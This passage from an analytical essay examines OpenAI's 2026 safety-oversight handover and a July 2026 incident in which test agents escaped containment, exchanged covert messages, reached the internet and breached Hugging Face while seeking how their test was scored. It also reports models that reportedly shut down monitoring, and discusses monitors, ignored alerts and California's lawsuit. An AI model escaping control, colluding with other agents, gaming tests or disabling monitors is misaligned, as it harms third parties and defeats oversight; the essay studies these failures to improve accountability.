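Chen answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), he said assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could request more. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks were still going on.

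Neither side has identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. They may partly be talking about different stages of Apollo's work, since OpenAI had described access in detail only for the first of the two. One training run could provide good evidence about what that run rewarded, but it couldn't show that no model had ever tried to undermine its developers during internal use, which is one of the claims Apollo is supposed to test.

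It is awkward that Chen was the one answering, because he is responsible for both the research and the safeguards that Apollo is assessing, and he appears to have a large say in what the assessors see. An executive responsible for neither would be better placed to decide what they see, or the committee could do it.

### Which checks would notice a handover?

None of these checks was designed to detect that a chief executive had stopped supervising a safety team. A Caremark suit might reveal it, but only after the company had been harmed and shareholders had obtained the board's papers. California and New York would learn of it if the change required a new framework, but the wording of OpenAI's framework is loose enough that the change probably wouldn't require one.

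The European code is the most promising of the existing rules. Signatories must describe in their frameworks who is responsible for systemic risk, and must send any updates to the EU's AI Office. If OpenAI's framework named the executive in the monitoring role, moving that job to the head of research should have prompted an update and perhaps some questions. The public might never hear about it, because companies don't have to publish the full framework they give the AI Office.

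Thezvi points out that none of the four embedded assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The closest to such a check is an assessment of about eight weeks that OpenAI and Transluce hope to begin in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect release decisions. An assessor with that information could trace a bad result through the managers who received it and see who decided what to do. Auditors in Illinois or under the White House Accord could do the same if their instructions covered it.

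Listing its shares wouldn't force OpenAI to announce such a change either. Listed American companies must disclose within four business days that a chief executive or president is leaving, but no comparable rule applies when a chief executive stays and stops supervising a team.

Britain already has a rule like this for banks. Since 2016, each senior manager at a bank has needed a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank must send regulators a new one when those responsibilities change significantly. The bank must also take reasonable steps to give an incoming manager the information needed to do the job. A similar rule for frontier labs would need only a few pages of paperwork. In March 2026, it would have required OpenAI to write down what Chen and Brockman were taking over, including whether either of them could now approve a release.

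## The 2026 agent incidents as a test of oversight

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. A written statement of who was responsible for what would have helped investigators. The attack came less than four months after Altman gave up direct oversight, so it is the obvious incident to examine for harm from the handover.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently linked to the tests. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The damage was limited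 partly because the agents were mostly looking for information about how OpenAI would score their test. Agents with the same access but a different goal could have done much more harm.

### From the handover to the lawsuit

Most of the dates from April to July come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The June entry is an allegation by the state of California, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

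| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Altman tells staff he is giving up direct oversight of safety and security |
| 20 April | An agent stores a file on a shared internal service in a way OpenAI did not intend |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents, which are supposed to work separately |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission; an internal team notices this and some of the messages |
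| June | OpenAI models allegedly access non-public data on Australian government websites |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the shared service fails, OpenAI opens a security incident and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start exchanging messages again |
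| 11–13 July | Agents breach Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports |
| 20 September | A model in training reaches the internet |
| 29 October | OpenAI publishes a replay of the attack through its newer monitoring |
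| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

The Australian incident apparently involved a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This would be consistent with California's complaint, which refers separately to foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. When OpenAI found out matters most for judging its oversight. If managers knew in June, they had a serious warning weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If they discovered it later while searching old records, the incident shows poor detection but not how they handled a warning.

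Early press accounts made OpenAI's delay look shorter than it was. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* reported that at least a week had passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI making the connection. OpenAI's report later dated the first observation to late May, about eight weeks before 20 July.

### Who was responsible for containment

OpenAI identifies the people involved only by role, so it is unclear whether Brockman's security staff, Chen's researchers or both were responsible for containing these tests. Different people knew about different parts of what was happening. An internal team had seen the messages and the internet access in May. On 27 June the on-call staff worked out that agents were communicating with each other and moving around the internal network. Yet on 5 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to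 incidents were unaware of the messages and their significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Staff seem to have treated the problem as an ordinary security fault. They removed exposed credentials, closed the route they knew about and rebuilt the service. The tests restarted on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

Most of the delay came before OpenAI understood the warnings. About 40 days passed between the late-May observation and the incident of 5 July, and another 15 passed before OpenAI made the connection between its agents and Hugging Face. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests almost immediately and disclosed its role within two days.

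Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the technical report as showing that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in its response to early warnings contributed to the attack. It has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, so presumably at least some of this was unclear in July.

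The split in reporting lines explains this failure only if the team that noticed the messages in May worked for Chen and the leaders who missed them in July worked for Brockman. OpenAI hasn't said that they did. If they did, this is roughly the failure one would expect after putting the team that measures danger and the team that contains it under different executives. Even then, Altman could have connected the information under the old arrangement only if word from both sides had reached him. Under either arrangement, a phone call between the teams would have been enough to connect it.

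*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) studied what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process, its planned remedies or the earlier incidents during training, so it can't explain why the May observation led to no action.

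OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and say this pressure affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat on the ExploitGym test had usually been given impossible tasks, some of which the test's outside developers had included by mistake. This bears on how well OpenAI had prepared the test. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

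Letting agents give up on such tasks might have removed much of the reason for the attack. OpenAI couldn't delete every unsolved task, though, because a test of new abilities has to include tasks that older models can't do.

### What the replay suggests about priorities

Before the attack, OpenAI used software to check its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct in many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents. The software did not cover the hacking tests, for which OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

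Business Today reported that when OpenAI replayed the attack, its newer monitoring raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI therefore probably had most of the technology it needed but had applied it elsewhere first.

That was a poor choice if the aim was to monitor the most dangerous work. An employee using a coding agent may notice when it does something strange, but nobody reads along during a hacking test with a thousand agents. OpenAI may have trusted the sealed environment to contain the agents, or wanted to save computing power. It has not explained the choice in enough detail to show whether money or launch dates influenced it.

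The replay also makes the new system look better than it is, because OpenAI had used what it learned from investigating the attack to improve its monitors' detection of similar behaviour. Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation. A more convincing test would use incidents that the monitor's developers hadn't seen, and count the monitor's false alarms during the same weeks.

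An alert also has to lead someone to act. On 27 June a tool raised an alert, and the staff who investigated it correctly identified the source but advised against stopping the test. The replay can show that OpenAI would have noticed the escape sooner, but not that anyone would have ended the run. OpenAI later set a 30-minute limit for ruling out a real problem, which addresses the failure to act on alerts.

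The 20 September escape tested both parts. The monitor flagged it quickly, but according to California's complaint, nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. If that is right, OpenAI took about four times as long as its own rule appears to allow, though this would still be a large improvement on the earlier delay of weeks.

Hindsight can make the June decision look worse than it was. If the on-call staff investigated fifty similar alerts a month and only one preceded a real attack, advising against a stop would be right 98% of the time. But the staff had already found agents communicating in a test that was supposed to isolate them. Even if letting the test continue was defensible, the leaders handling the next incident eight days later should have known about that finding.

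### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two areas of state law.

One of California's claims against OpenAI is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents access other organisations' systems without permission. The other claim is public nuisance, which concerns harm to a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the danger to everyone whose computers are connected to the internet outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

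The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This resembles the worry about the March handover, but a company can have such a culture no matter who supervises its safety team, so California could win without showing that the handover made any difference.

The complaint says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure counts losses of control that the company itself reported, not successful attacks, and some may have been minor. But according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit, roughly a third of the total at most.

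Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. His office says the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates his subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK dates it to October.

The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and end the alleged nuisance. It also seeks the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue in late November. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misled customer as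 a separate violation. The order to change OpenAI's practices is likely to matter more, especially if it includes deadlines and outside checks.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. His response is a stronger answer to the charge that OpenAI did nothing after July than to the charge that it ignored earlier warnings.

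OpenAI does not appear to have filed a response in court by early December. Bonta repeated in his newsletter that the company had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, but he gave no new evidence. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

The case could still produce better evidence about oversight than any review so far. If it goes ahead, the state can normally seek internal emails and question witnesses under oath. Because Bonta is also suing the Foundation, he may be able to ask what its safety committee knew before the attack.

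### Did the handover make a difference?

The handover was one of many changes that came before the attack. OpenAI's models also got better at hacking, Brockman took over the product organisation, the company needed more cash, and Chen announced the merger of safety and research. Any of these changes, or none, could have affected how OpenAI ran its tests.

Altman's withdrawal is unlikely to have enabled the agents' escape. The first unexpected file appeared only 27 days after his message, and the weaknesses behind the attack were probably older. According to its technical report, OpenAI had "historically" concentrated its monitoring on internal coding rather than research. Staff had warned for years about lax security, and models had reportedly shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests. Altman would have had direct oversight while at least some of these problems developed.

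The handover could more plausibly have slowed OpenAI's response. But in the published account, the on-call staff gave the advice on 27 June, and there is no sign that their findings reached Chen or Brockman. If the findings stopped with the on-call staff, a longer reporting line would have done little to slow the response.

Executives influence how on-call staff handle incidents, because they decide what those staff must report and who can stop a test. A chief executive who met his head of security every week might have asked about those rules in April or May. Altman could also have asked in 2025, when he supervised the safety team directly, but OpenAI still didn't have clear enough rules by the following summer. Sources told The New York Times that he was not closely involved in daily security decisions. If that was already true before March, the handover changed less than the announcement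 suggested.

Commercial pressure is a separate explanation with somewhat better support. The two employees who complained about monitoring were reportedly told that launch dates meant the tests couldn't wait. However, the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, though, and researchers can be in a hurry without a launch date.

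### Incidents under other reporting lines

Agents from companies other than OpenAI have also carried out attacks. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* notes that Anthropic and Meta later made similar admissions about their own systems. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Pusateri's remark about every major lab would include Google, but a lab can identify a problem without its own agents having attacked anyone.

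Amodei still shares formal responsibility for Anthropic's models, so the company's incidents show that agents can get out of control without a handover like OpenAI's. The handover may still have done harm, because better oversight might have made OpenAI's incident shorter or smaller.

Anthropic's incidents suggest that OpenAI's reporting line is not a complete explanation. But Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares, which put it under some of the same financial pressure, so the comparison is little help in judging whether money played a part. We also cannot rank the labs by how many incidents each reports, because a lab that searches its records thoroughly will find more.

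Faster progress in model capabilities is probably the best explanation for why the escapes happened. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that labs could no longer guarantee containment under current systems, and that researchers didn't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. An OpenAI employee quoted by The Decoder said it was impossible to patch everything that "a creative AI can do". But surprising capabilities don't excuse the eight weeks in which staff saw the behaviour and the right people didn't learn what it meant.

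A shared contractor could explain a cluster of incidents if it had set up tests badly for several labs. This doesn't seem to fit the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI ran the tests involved on its own systems. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI also described incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular as separate. A shared test is a more plausible common cause, since any lab using ExploitGym might have given its agents the same impossible tasks.

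Weak practice across the industry fits more of the evidence. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) recalls testimony to Congress that many frontier companies mainly rely on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. If competitors had the same gaps, OpenAI's safety team might have accepted them under any executive. The attack would then be less specific to OpenAI, though a lab that copies its competitors' weak controls is still responsible for them.

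### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Several of these causes could have worked together. More capable agents and weak controls may have made an escape likely, and confusion over who was responsible may have let it continue. The table lists what would help distinguish the causes.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The March handover | Warnings that reached Altman before March but stopped with his deputies afterwards | Equally slow responses while he still supervised the teams |
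| Commercial pressure | Managers refusing to delay tests because of launches or costs | The same lapses in work with no deadline or budget limit |
| Faster capability gains | Escapes at every lab once its models reach a similar level | Equally capable models staying contained under better controls |
| Shared contractors or tests | The same firm, test or faulty setup behind several incidents | No such link between them |
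| Weak industry practice | The same gaps at labs with different reporting lines | Competitors already monitoring similar tests in early 2026 |

If OpenAI's list of more than 80 losses of control includes dates, investigators could start by using it to compare how long OpenAI took to stop a run before and after 24 March, then compare the change with Anthropic's over the same period. Suppose the typical delay rose from two days to six at OpenAI and from two to five at Anthropic. Three of OpenAI's four extra days might then reflect something both labs faced, such as more capable models. The fourth would need an explanation specific to OpenAI, which could be the July merger rather than Altman's absence.

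METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. It wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff, The Decoder reports. Most of this access would explain why the agents misbehaved. The interviews would be most useful for explaining why people let the agents continue, especially if investigators could check the answers against emails and duty logs.

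The decision to restart the hacking tests on 7 July, after two days of repairs, may be the most useful one to investigate. If a security engineer judged the repairs sufficient without knowing about the agents' messages, Altman's absence probably had little to do with the decision. If someone asked for more time and Chen or Brockman refused, the handover would matter much more, and investigators would need to ask whether Altman would have agreed to wait.
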